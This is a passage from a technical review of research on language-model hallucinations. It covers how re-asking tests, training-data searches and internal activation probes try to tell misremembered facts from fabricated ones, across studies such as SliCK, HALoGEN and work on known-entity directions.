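Kim and colleagues also measured how often existing methods failed to detect each kind of error. The table shows these miss rates and the correction rates for the seven methods based on uncertainty estimates, all as average percentages. The correction rate is the share of detected errors that were corrected.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
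|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, answer-only instructions | 34.2 | 35.6 | 22.9 |
| Missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50.4 | 35.9 | 30.8 |
| Corrected, answer-only instructions | 3.9 | 29.5 | 0.0 |
| Corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 2.2 | 30.4 | 0.4 |

The gap in correction is large and consistent. The gap in detection appears mainly in the second version of the test, where the methods missed half the confabulations. In that version, the confabulations were the ones the models asserted even when they could have said "I don't know", and they made up only 4 percent of the errors. The methods also varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 20 points in every miss rate, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular method.

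Part of the 30 percent correction rate for semantic illusions may come from giving the model another try. A random paraphrase corrects the median illusion 13 to 17 percent of the time, and the average is probably higher because a few questions are much easier to correct. This makes the repair methods less impressive, but it doesn't undermine the labels, since another try hardly ever helped with confabulations.

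### Ignorance and error in six answers

In earlier work, Simhi and colleagues first established which questions a model could answer and then tried to make it answer them incorrectly. For each question, they collected six answers under a neutral prompt with three sample questions and answers. They generated one answer by choosing the most probable word at each step (greedy decoding) and the other five with some randomness. They treated the model as knowing the answer if all six were right, and as not knowing it if none were.

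In *HACK*, the follow-up study, Llama 3.1 8B got 66.0 percent of the TriviaQA questions right all six times and 30.6 percent wrong all six times. It gave a mix of right and wrong answers to only 3.4 percent. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it got 30.8 percent right every time and 64.4 percent wrong every time, with mixed answers to the other 4.8 percent.

The researchers then changed the prompt for the questions that a model had answered correctly six times. With mild changes, such as an instruction to be accurate or a request in the voice of a nervous student, the models got 4 to 14 percent of these questions wrong. When the prompt included three false answers to other questions, the error rate reached 24 percent. For example, Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the neutral prompt, but named the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and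 "meticulously accurate".

These are convincing cases of misrecall, because six correct answers in a row are unlikely to be luck when many answers are possible. The "ignorant" label is less reliable. Among the TriviaQA questions that Llama did not always answer correctly, 90 percent never received a correct answer. Kim and colleagues found a much lower share, 38 percent, among the errors in their test, which also included Llama 3.1 8B and TriviaQA. Their questions and scoring differed, but they also gave the models far more chances and varied the wording. Rewording the question would probably correct many errors that are labeled as ignorance after six answers to one prompt.

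A single change of prompt also reveals only some of the facts a model misremembers. Simhi and colleagues compared two ways of provoking errors in the same model, and only 29 to 47 percent of the combined errors appeared under both.

### Four grades of knowledge

The tests so far sort questions into those a model can answer and those it can't, but a model can also know a fact partially. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced a four-grade scale called SliCK. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of sample questions and answers. For each set, they collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 per question.

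| Grade | Rule | Example question | Right answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answers always right | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answers sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answers never right, random ones sometimes | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | 17% |
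| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | 36% |

The team checked whether the grades predicted later answers. They fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on MaybeKnown questions that were not in the test set. It then correctly answered 98.4 percent of the HighlyKnown test questions, 69.9 percent of the MaybeKnown, 12.1 percent of the WeaklyKnown and 1.0 percent of the Unknown. The top and bottom grades therefore predict later answers well. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions was closer to accuracy on Unknown questions than on MaybeKnown ones, although Kim and colleagues' rule would treat both WeaklyKnown and MaybeKnown facts as accessible.

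*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) still uses these grades, but keeps only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts to separate what a model already knew from what it learns in training. Leaving out the grades in between makes the comparison cleaner but removes the cases where misrecall is hardest to tell from fabrication.

### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

A fact can be in the parameters even if rewording never brings it out. Calderon and colleagues therefore test for storage with the Wikipedia text that leads up to a fact, asking the model either to continue the text or to answer a question about the fact. For each task or question *q*, they collect eight answers and calculate

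*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. The fact counts as stored if *g* exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks. It counts as known only if *g* exceeds 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, two of which ask for the second entity in the sentence and two for the first. Calderon and colleagues repeat the ordinary questions with thinking turned on and sort the facts into five groups.

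| Group | Stored? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Missing facts accounted for only a small part of the strongest models' errors, but even with thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 could not recall 11 to 12 percent of the facts. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85 percent at one billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. Recall failures became more common over the same range because the larger models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall.

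Popularity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3 percent of those from the least visited. So a wrong answer from this model about the least visited pages is much more likely to be a misrecall than a fabrication.

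Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of stored facts when the question followed the direction of the original text and 74 percent when it was reversed. When the same questions were multiple choice, the reversed ones were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models could recognise answers they failed to produce, so a set of paraphrases that all run in one direction will miss some stored facts.

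Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the tests measured whether one style was harder overall. If rewording makes half the questions harder and the other half easier, the average stays the same even though many individual answers change from wrong to right.

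Giving the model the article does more than reword the question, because the surrounding text might let the model work out a fact it had never stored. Calderon and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding facts that were easy to guess and turning thinking off for the storage test. The results with thinking also support their labels, because thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5 to 20 percent of those it had apparently not stored.

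### How thinking brings out an answer

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined why thinking helps with simple questions that don't need several steps. They sampled up to 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off, and measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. Thinking raised pass@*k* for every model on both question sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified at high *k*. A tester who re-asked that model 100 times without thinking would therefore have missed many correct answers that it could produce with thinking on.

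Some of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation alone. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on the first answer rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from templates.

Related facts helped as well. With thinking off, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement about the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking off. It again answered correctly, but when given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. The model had produced the list itself, so the list made the answer easier to recall without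 adding outside information.

Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 percent of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the shares were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce both false reasoning and false answers, but a smaller gap remained among answers to the same question.

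Even with thinking, a model may not produce every answer it knows. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model's internal signals identify the right answer perfectly, but the model is very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling. Every re-asking test would wrongly count such a case as a confabulation.

### What the confabulation rate limits

Testing more paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because later wrong answers don't erase a correct one. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the confabulation rate as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, the share of facts that no prompt can bring out.

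This holds under the answer-only instructions, where the models confabulated on nearly every question they never answered correctly. It fails when the models may say "I don't know". The confabulation rate was then 4 percent, but the models also never correctly answered the 32 percent of questions labelled as expressed uncertainty, so the upper bound is 36 percent.

The bound also does not apply to facts the model lacks, because a model can guess correctly. Some questions labelled as semantic illusions may therefore involve facts it never stored.

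### When a right answer is a guess

If each try has probability *p* of being right by luck, the chance of at least one right answer in *k* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model with no information about Halvik picks one of the 60 years from 1841 to 1900 at random each time, its chance of giving 1887 at least once is 15 percent after ten tries, 40 percent after 30 and 92 percent after 150. Kim and colleagues' design allows 150 tries, because it combines ten paraphrases with three instructions and five sampling settings.

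Real replies are far from independent. A model often repeats its most likely guess, so it makes fewer different guesses than the number of tries suggests. For the same reason, a typical answer comes up more often than one time in 60. A lucky guess is most likely when few answers are plausible, as with a person's nationality or occupation. In Gekhman and colleagues' WeaklyKnown example, a model asked what Scott McGrew does gave answers that included film director, actor, musician and journalist. Journalist is right, but a model that listed common occupations at random would soon reach it too.

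The measurement of ΔI shows that the paraphrases contain no hints, but it doesn't rule out that the model guessed correctly without one.

Luck probably doesn't explain most of Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions. If a model had a one in 60 chance of guessing correctly each time, it would get four or more of 30 paraphrases right on fewer than one question in 500, and the median semantic illusion had at least four right. But half of the semantic illusions had fewer correct answers than the median, and some questions have far fewer than 60 plausible answers.

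Testers can reduce the problem by requiring more than one correct answer, as Calderon and colleagues do with their majority rule. They can also choose questions with many possible answers. *Thinking to Recall* uses four kinds of question from EntityQuestions, chosen partly for this reason.

A tester could also measure the model's guesses directly by asking the same ten wordings of the question about several invented chemists, such as Renske Oldmaar. If the model answers "1887" as often for them as for Halvik, one correct answer about Halvik is no evidence that it had stored anything about her.

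### Errors that a model repeats

Model 2 gave 1878 every time, so its error counts as a confabulation. But suppose Halvik's obituary misprints her birth year as 1878. The model has then recalled its training text correctly and invented nothing. More paraphrases won't help, because the model learned the wrong year and never saw the right one. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge in *HACK* that a confident error without knowledge may come from memorised misinformation.

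The repeated answer could also be entity confusion, with the model attaching Halvig's birth year to the wrong chemist every time. It could also be a fabrication, because a model with no information may give the same typical year each time. Dahl and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that attributed many unrelated legal opinions to the same judge.

Some researchers measure consistency directly. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates how widely they are spread over the groups. In bits, the formula is

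*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Counting the original answer and leaving out Model 3's "I don't know", *H* is 0 for Model 2, 0.68 for Model 1 and 2.92 for Model 3.

Model 3's high value is good evidence that it was guessing, at least about the exact year. But Model 2 had the lowest value even though it never gave the right answer, while Model 1 sometimes did. Consistency shows how strongly a model favours an answer, and that answer can be a learned falsehood, another person's detail or a stereotype. This helps explain why detectors based on uncertainty missed so many of the confabulations that remained when models could answer "I don't know".

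### Names with no right answer

The re-asking test can't separate misrecall from fabrication when the entity doesn't exist. No birth year is correct for Renske Oldmaar, so no paraphrase can reveal a semantic illusion. Any confident set of answers would be a confabulation by definition, so the tester would learn nothing from the label. The same problem arises for real people when nobody has established the answer, such as whether Halvik taught evening classes.

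A tester can still re-ask such questions to see whether the model ever abstains and whether its answers vary. If the model gives Oldmaar a different birth year each time, it is probably guessing. If the year stays the same, the model may have taken it from someone with a similar name, or it may just be making the same guess each time.

Invented people could help to check the re-asking test. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies of made-up people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They trained models on some of the biographies and withheld others, so they knew which facts each model had seen. The training text says that Darreus Hsiao, for example, studied dentistry, so a question about his subject has a right answer even though he does not exist.

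Dang and colleagues used this design to study how training on new facts causes errors, but a tester could also use it to study re-asking, by giving such a model ten paraphrases of a question about each invented person. Correct answers about withheld people would show how often luck produces a semantic illusion, and persistent errors about people in the training text would show how often a confabulation conceals a fact the model had seen. The results might still overstate how well re-asking works for someone like Halvik, because a model may recall facts from deliberate training more easily than a date that appeared once in an old obituary.

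## Tracing errors to training data and internal activations

Dang and colleagues knew which facts their models had seen because they wrote the training text themselves. With other models, an evaluator who wants evidence beyond the answers can examine the training text or the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes a prompt. Both can help show whether the model has information about an entity. The evaluator must still check separately whether the entity exists and whether the answer is true.

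### Types A, B and C

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models to 10,923 prompts, on tasks ranging from computer code to biographies. They then searched large text collections for the origin of some of the errors, which they sorted into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data.
- Type B: an incorrect fact was in the training data, or a true one that misleads out of context.
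- Type C: neither was there, and the model generalised too far from other text.

They describe Type A as incorrect recollection and Type C as fabrication. This resembles the distinction between misrecall and fabrication, but it depends on what the documents contain, not on what the model stored. The types can also overlap. If a collection includes news articles that correctly place Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that place it in Kenya, a model that answers Kenya makes an error that is both Type A and Type B.

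The most detailed figures are for software packages, bundles of reusable code that programs import by name. Ravichander and colleagues asked the models to write Python programs to solve 1,085 problems, then looked up every imported package in PyPI, the main index of Python packages, and in Python's own documentation. For eight models, they searched a text collection for the package names found in neither source.

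| Model | Text searched | Missing packages found in it |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama 2 13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama 2 70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama 3 8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

A match counts as Type B. The researchers read the matching documents for five packages per model and found that some names referred to a file in someone's own project, so importing them works only there. Others were functions inside a package or came from programs in another language.

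Some of the matches are not errors. One of the missing packages, "rest_framework", is the correct import name for a popular web package that PyPI lists as "djangorestframework". Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that some packages have a different name in the index. The checker then marks correct code as a hallucination, and the search finds the name because programmers routinely use it. Other names, like "your_module" and "yourapp", are placeholders for the reader to replace. The table therefore overstates how often the models repeated falsehoods from their training data.

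### Impossible meetings and senators' colleges

Two other tasks concern people. In the first, Ravichander and colleagues made 1,500 pairs of notable people whose lives did not overlap and asked models about each pair's "famous meeting". OLMo answered as if the meeting had happened for 1,256 pairs, Llama 2 13B for 410 and Llama 3 8B for 115. The researchers traced 100 errors from each of these models. In the second task, they asked whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, using only combinations that never occurred. A model that answered yes had to name a senator, and so made a false claim about where that person studied. For this task, they analysed 500 instances from OLMo and five Llama models.

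| Type | Rule for an impossible meeting | Rule for a senator's college |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both people's birth and death dates occur in documents that name them | The data include a Wikipedia article with the correct college |
| B | Both names occur in one document | The wrong college occurs with the senator's name, and a sample of ten documents supports the false claim |
| C | Either person's dates never occur in a document with the name | The name never occurs with the correct college or the wrong one |

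The two names in an impossible meeting rarely appeared in the same document, so Type B errors were rare and the meetings had little basis in the training text. For the senators, C4 often contained the correct college, so many of the Llama models' errors were Type A.

The rules for meetings fit the question poorly. They treat the dates as the correct fact, but a model that had stored all four dates would still need to compare them. The rules also give each answer a single type, even though one answer can contain different kinds of error. Falcon 40B, which was not one of the three traced models, described a long friendship between the comedian Joan Rivers and Irene Stefani, an Italian missionary who died in 1930, before Rivers was born. It said the two wrote a play called *Fun City* in 1965. Rivers did co-write a play with that title, which opened on Broadway in 1972, so the play looks misremembered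 while the friendship looks invented.

The senator questions have a different weakness, because they don't test whether the model can say where a given senator studied. The prompt requires a yes or no first, and a model that has written "yes" must then supply a name. Mixtral 8x7B, asked for a Kentucky senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, answered John Breckinridge. It may have stored his real college without using it. To find out whether this was a failure of recall, a tester would have to ask the model directly where Breckinridge studied.

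### Why a match does not prove knowledge

A Type A label shows only that the model had a chance to learn the fact. Training adjusts the parameters slightly for each batch of text, so a date that occurs in one document may leave no usable trace. The smallest Gemma 3 model was presumably trained on Wikipedia, yet Calderon and colleagues found that it hadn't stored most of the Wikipedia facts in their test. A corpus search would still label its wrong answers about these facts Type A.

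According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none. So even when a search finds a false statement in the training data, the model may have made the same error independently. Suppose a model gives 1878 as the birth year of Teodora Halvik, the minor dye chemist born in 1887, and one genealogy website also has 1878. The model may have learned the wrong year from the website, or swapped the digits just as the website's author did. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the model without that page and see whether the error went away. Ravichander and colleagues leave such tests to future work. For a large model, each test could require a full training run.

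A search can also match a document that contains the right words but doesn't state the fact. If a trade directory lists Teodora Halvik among the staff of a firm founded in 1887, a program that looks for her name and "1887" in the same document will report a match.

### Missed wordings and undisclosed data

The opposite mistake creates a false Type C. Suppose Halvik's obituary never gave her birth year, but said that she died on 31 December 1951, aged 64. A reader can work out that she was born in 1887, and a model might too, but a search for "1887" would miss the obituary. A search for her full name would also miss a document that calls her "Mlle Halvik". The evaluator would conclude that the model had no source and fabricated its answer, when it may have garbled a fact it had learned in another form.

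Ravichander and colleagues searched the training data for facts much as the models had stated them, and they acknowledge that the data could contain the same facts implicitly. In one of their smaller analyses, they examined 50 hallucinated statements from OLMo's summaries of news articles. About 23 added an outside fact, and 20 of those were specific enough to trace. They sampled ten relevant documents for each of the 20 and found no support, but documents outside the sample might have contained it.

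Absence from a training corpus is harder to establish for facts than for names. Jung and Gonen searched Dolma to check that their invented names referred to nothing. A search for a name has to cover only a few spellings, whereas a search for someone's birth date has to cover dozens of ways of stating it.

Outsiders can't reliably search the training text of most commercial models, because the developers don't publish it. Of the eight models in the package analysis, only OLMo came with public training data, so Ravichander and colleagues used stand-ins for the others. C4 is a collection of web pages that Meta listed as a source for its first Llama model, and OpenWebText is a public recreation of the text that OpenAI used for GPT-2. A match in a stand-in shows that the statement was on the web, where the model might have encountered it. A miss is even weaker evidence, since GPT-4, for example,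 presumably trained on far more text than OpenWebText contains. The highest share in the package table, 72 percent for Llama 3 70B, is based on only 29 names and on a collection that the model may not have used.

### Directions for known and unknown names

Evaluators can study a model's activations even when its training data is undisclosed, but they need access to the model's internals. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognises a name. They studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two open models from Google, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

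At each layer, a model represents each token as a vector, and the individual numbers in it seldom correspond to anything recognisable. Ferrando and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites the vector *x* as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a direction, each *a* is that direction's strength, and *b* is a constant. Training brings the sum as close as possible to *x* while penalising every nonzero *a*, so only a few directions are active for any one token. Researchers can work out what a direction responds to by reading the text that activates it.

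The team took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked each model for facts about them, such as the city where a player was born. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every one wrong, and discarded the rest. The unknown entities were therefore real ones that the model couldn't describe. Then, for each direction, they calculated

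separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it.

Some directions were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best ones were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same pair separated the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from the invented title "Turquoise Submarine". On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity directions were active more often.

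Ferrando and colleagues admit that their labels contain mistakes, since a model can guess a fact about an unknown player or fail to recall one about a player it knows. The labels also apply to whole entities rather than to individual facts. A player counts as known if the model gets his team and birthplace right, even if it has never learned his height. An active known-entity direction therefore suggests that the model has learned something about the player, but it may not have learned the fact in the question.

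### Changing the directions

To find out whether the directions affect behaviour, the team added them to the model's vector as it read the question:

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*

The number α sets the size of the change. The tests used 100 questions about unknown entities and versions of the models trained for conversation, which sometimes decline to answer. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and altering the model's parameters so that no layer could write to the unknown-entity direction reduced them greatly. In one example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, and the altered model made up an answer. Adding the unknown-entity direction could also make the model refuse to answer about a famous player.

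As a control, the researchers added ten other randomly chosen directions at the same strength. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These were large changes, with α set at about twice the length of the vector, so they show that the directions can control refusal, but not how much the directions contribute when the model runs without intervention.

The directions also affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2, components called attention heads copy information from the name to the place where the answer begins. They give more weight to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduced that weight even for known names. The model might therefore fail to retrieve a stored fact because its activations marked the name as unknown, and this misrecall would look like missing knowledge.

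Asking the model whether it recognises a name is less informative. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it leaned towards "yes". Adding the unknown-entity direction to questions about known names made "yes" less likely.

### A refusal that a familiar name switches off

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a similar account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model refuses by default, and "known entity" features, which are internal directions like those Ferrando and colleagues found, suppress the refusal. The model therefore answers when a familiar name activates these features and otherwise declines.

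This arrangement works as long as the model can recall the requested fact about a name it recognizes. If it can't, the refusal is already off and the model answers anyway. In Anthropic's example, the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model apparently had no title of his to give. The wrong answer was a real paper from his field, so a checker would record it as a detail true of somebody else.

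This account would explain why Fan and colleagues found more hallucination on niche papers and artworks than on invented ones.

A model can also state a wrong fact about a familiar entity. In *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering with entity features still worked on that answer, so the features don't track whether the answer is true.

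Anthropic's account comes from tracing a few chosen prompts in one model. It can't apply to all models, because some hardly ever refuse and so have no default refusal for a familiar name to suppress.

### Degrees of familiarity

Recognition may not be all or nothing. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, published in July, tested twelve models on 1,440 Polish names. Of these, 1,200 belonged to real athletes, writers, musicians and cities, in ten groups from the least to the most viewed pages on Polish Wikipedia. The other 240 were inventions. Brzezinka recorded each model's activations at the end of the question, before it had produced any of its answer, and trained a simple classifier called a probe on them:

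familiarity = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the activation vector, and training adjusts *w* and *b* so that the score is close to 1 for popular names and close to 0 for invented ones.

Brzezinka measured the result with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real name scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probe's AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.93 for the largest model in each of four families, tested on 240 real and 80 invented names not used to train it. A classifier that used only the letters in the names reached 0.79, so part of the probe's signal could come from how the names are spelled.

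In the seven models with extensive training on Polish text, the familiarity score also rose with popularity. Among real names, its correlation with page views ranged from 0.28 to 0.57, compared with at most 0.11 in the other five models. For two of the seven, Brzezinka could compare the model before and after its developers gave it extra training on Polish. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This suggests that the score partly reflects how much text about a person the model was trained on, although page views are only a rough measure of how often the training text mentions someone.

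Familiarity with a name affects whether some models answer, but not others. Bielik 11B, Qwen3 14B and PLLuM 12B each answered all 1,600 prompts, including 400 about invented names. Gemma 4 12B refused 44 percent of prompts about real names and 62 percent of those about invented ones. It also refused more than half of the prompts about real people but only 3 percent of those about real cities, so familiarity can't be the only cause.

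Brzezinka then shifted Gemma 4 12B's activations along the familiarity direction, using the names of 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Shifting the well-known names towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24 to 100 percent. Shifting the other two groups towards "familiar" reduced refusals from 73 percent to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies. Shifts of the same size in random directions never produced a refusal and instead garbled the text. These results agree with Ferrando and colleagues' findings in an older Gemma model. But Brzezinka calculated the direction from the same athletes used to test it, which may exaggerate the effect. The shift was also applied throughout the answer, not only while the model read the name.

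Brzezinka points out that a model can register that an entity exists without having any usable facts about it. The probe learned to separate popular names from invented ones, so a high score shows a name resembles the popular ones. Its training didn't involve specific facts, such as a birth year.

### A real mountain and a fictional one

A model's confidence in its next word can be almost the same for a recalled fact and an invented one. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) gave Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, two nearly identical sentences to continue. One described Mount Cook as the tallest peak in New Zealand's Southern Alps, and the other said the same of "Mount Silverhorn", which Tuomi made up. Phi-2 produced the correct height for Mount Cook, 3,724 metres, and a height of about 2,800 metres for Mount Silverhorn. The entropy of the next word, which measures how widely the model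 spreads its probability over possible words, was 2.14 for the real mountain and 2.36 for the fictional one.

Contrastive projection compares the activations behind the two answers. Tuomi subtracts one vector from the other and converts the difference into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary:

scores = (*h*_real − *h*_fictional) × *W*

where *W* is the matrix that the model normally uses to choose its next word. Words with the highest scores are those that the real name favours, and words with the lowest are those that the fictional name favours. Mount Cook favoured "volcano", "climbers" and "Peaks", while Mount Silverhorn favoured only round numbers such as 1100 and 1200. In similar comparisons of real and invented scientists, Nikola Tesla's name favoured words about electricity, and the invented names favoured little except pieces of themselves.

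These words show what the model associates with a name, and the associations can be false. Mount Cook, for example, is not a volcano. The words also don't show that the model had stored the height, since words about climbers and peaks would suit any large mountain. The model did give the exact figure, which suggests that it had. Checking that a name is invented is difficult here too. Silberhorn, one letter different, is a real peak of about 3,300 metres in the same range, so some of what the model produced for Mount Silverhorn could have come from Silberhorn.

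The comparison is one hand-built example, and Tuomi selected the published cases from several hundred readings. Entropy did separate the paper's real inventors, at 1.5 to 2.5, from its invented ones, at 3.4 to 6.3. The mountains therefore show that entropy can fail to distinguish recall from invention, but not how often it fails. The method also requires a matched second prompt, and a word's absence from the list doesn't prove that the model stored nothing related to it.

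### How well the signals predict real errors

Most of these experiments separate kinds of name, which is easier than predicting whether a particular answer is wrong. Ferrando and colleagues tried the harder task by looking for a different set of directions, whose strength differed between right and wrong answers to questions the models had not refused. The best direction in Gemma 2B, an older small model, had an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out questions. It is also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The test covered films, cities and songs but left out basketball players, because the model refused almost every question about them.

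Brzezinka tested the familiarity probe on both tasks and compared it with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. For the second task, a language model judged five answers about each of 240 real entities, and an entity counted as wrong if most of its answers were wrong. The table gives the AUROC for each model.

| Model | Real or invented: familiarity probe | Real or invented: semantic entropy | Wrong or right: familiarity probe | Wrong or right: semantic entropy |
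|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The probe was clearly better than semantic entropy at telling real names from invented ones, but it was better at detecting errors only for Qwen3. That result is unreliable because Qwen3 was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 entities. The figure for Gemma 4 is low because the judge usually marked refusals as correct, and Gemma refused most often on unfamiliar names, so those names appeared to have good answers. Without the refusals, only 13 of 149 entities had mostly correct answers, too few for a reliable estimate. Bielik gives the fairest comparison, and its difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

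Brzezinka found that familiarity helped predict wrong answers from Bielik and Qwen3, even after accounting for each page's popularity and the kind of entity. But Brzezinka, like Ferrando and colleagues, graded answers only as right or wrong, so a detector could score well on either test without separating invented details from misremembered ones.

A more direct test would first sort errors by whether rewording the question corrects them, then compare the activations behind the two groups. Familiarity with the name might not distinguish the groups. If a model trained on Halvik's obituary, her name could be familiar whether or not its parameters had kept the year 1887.
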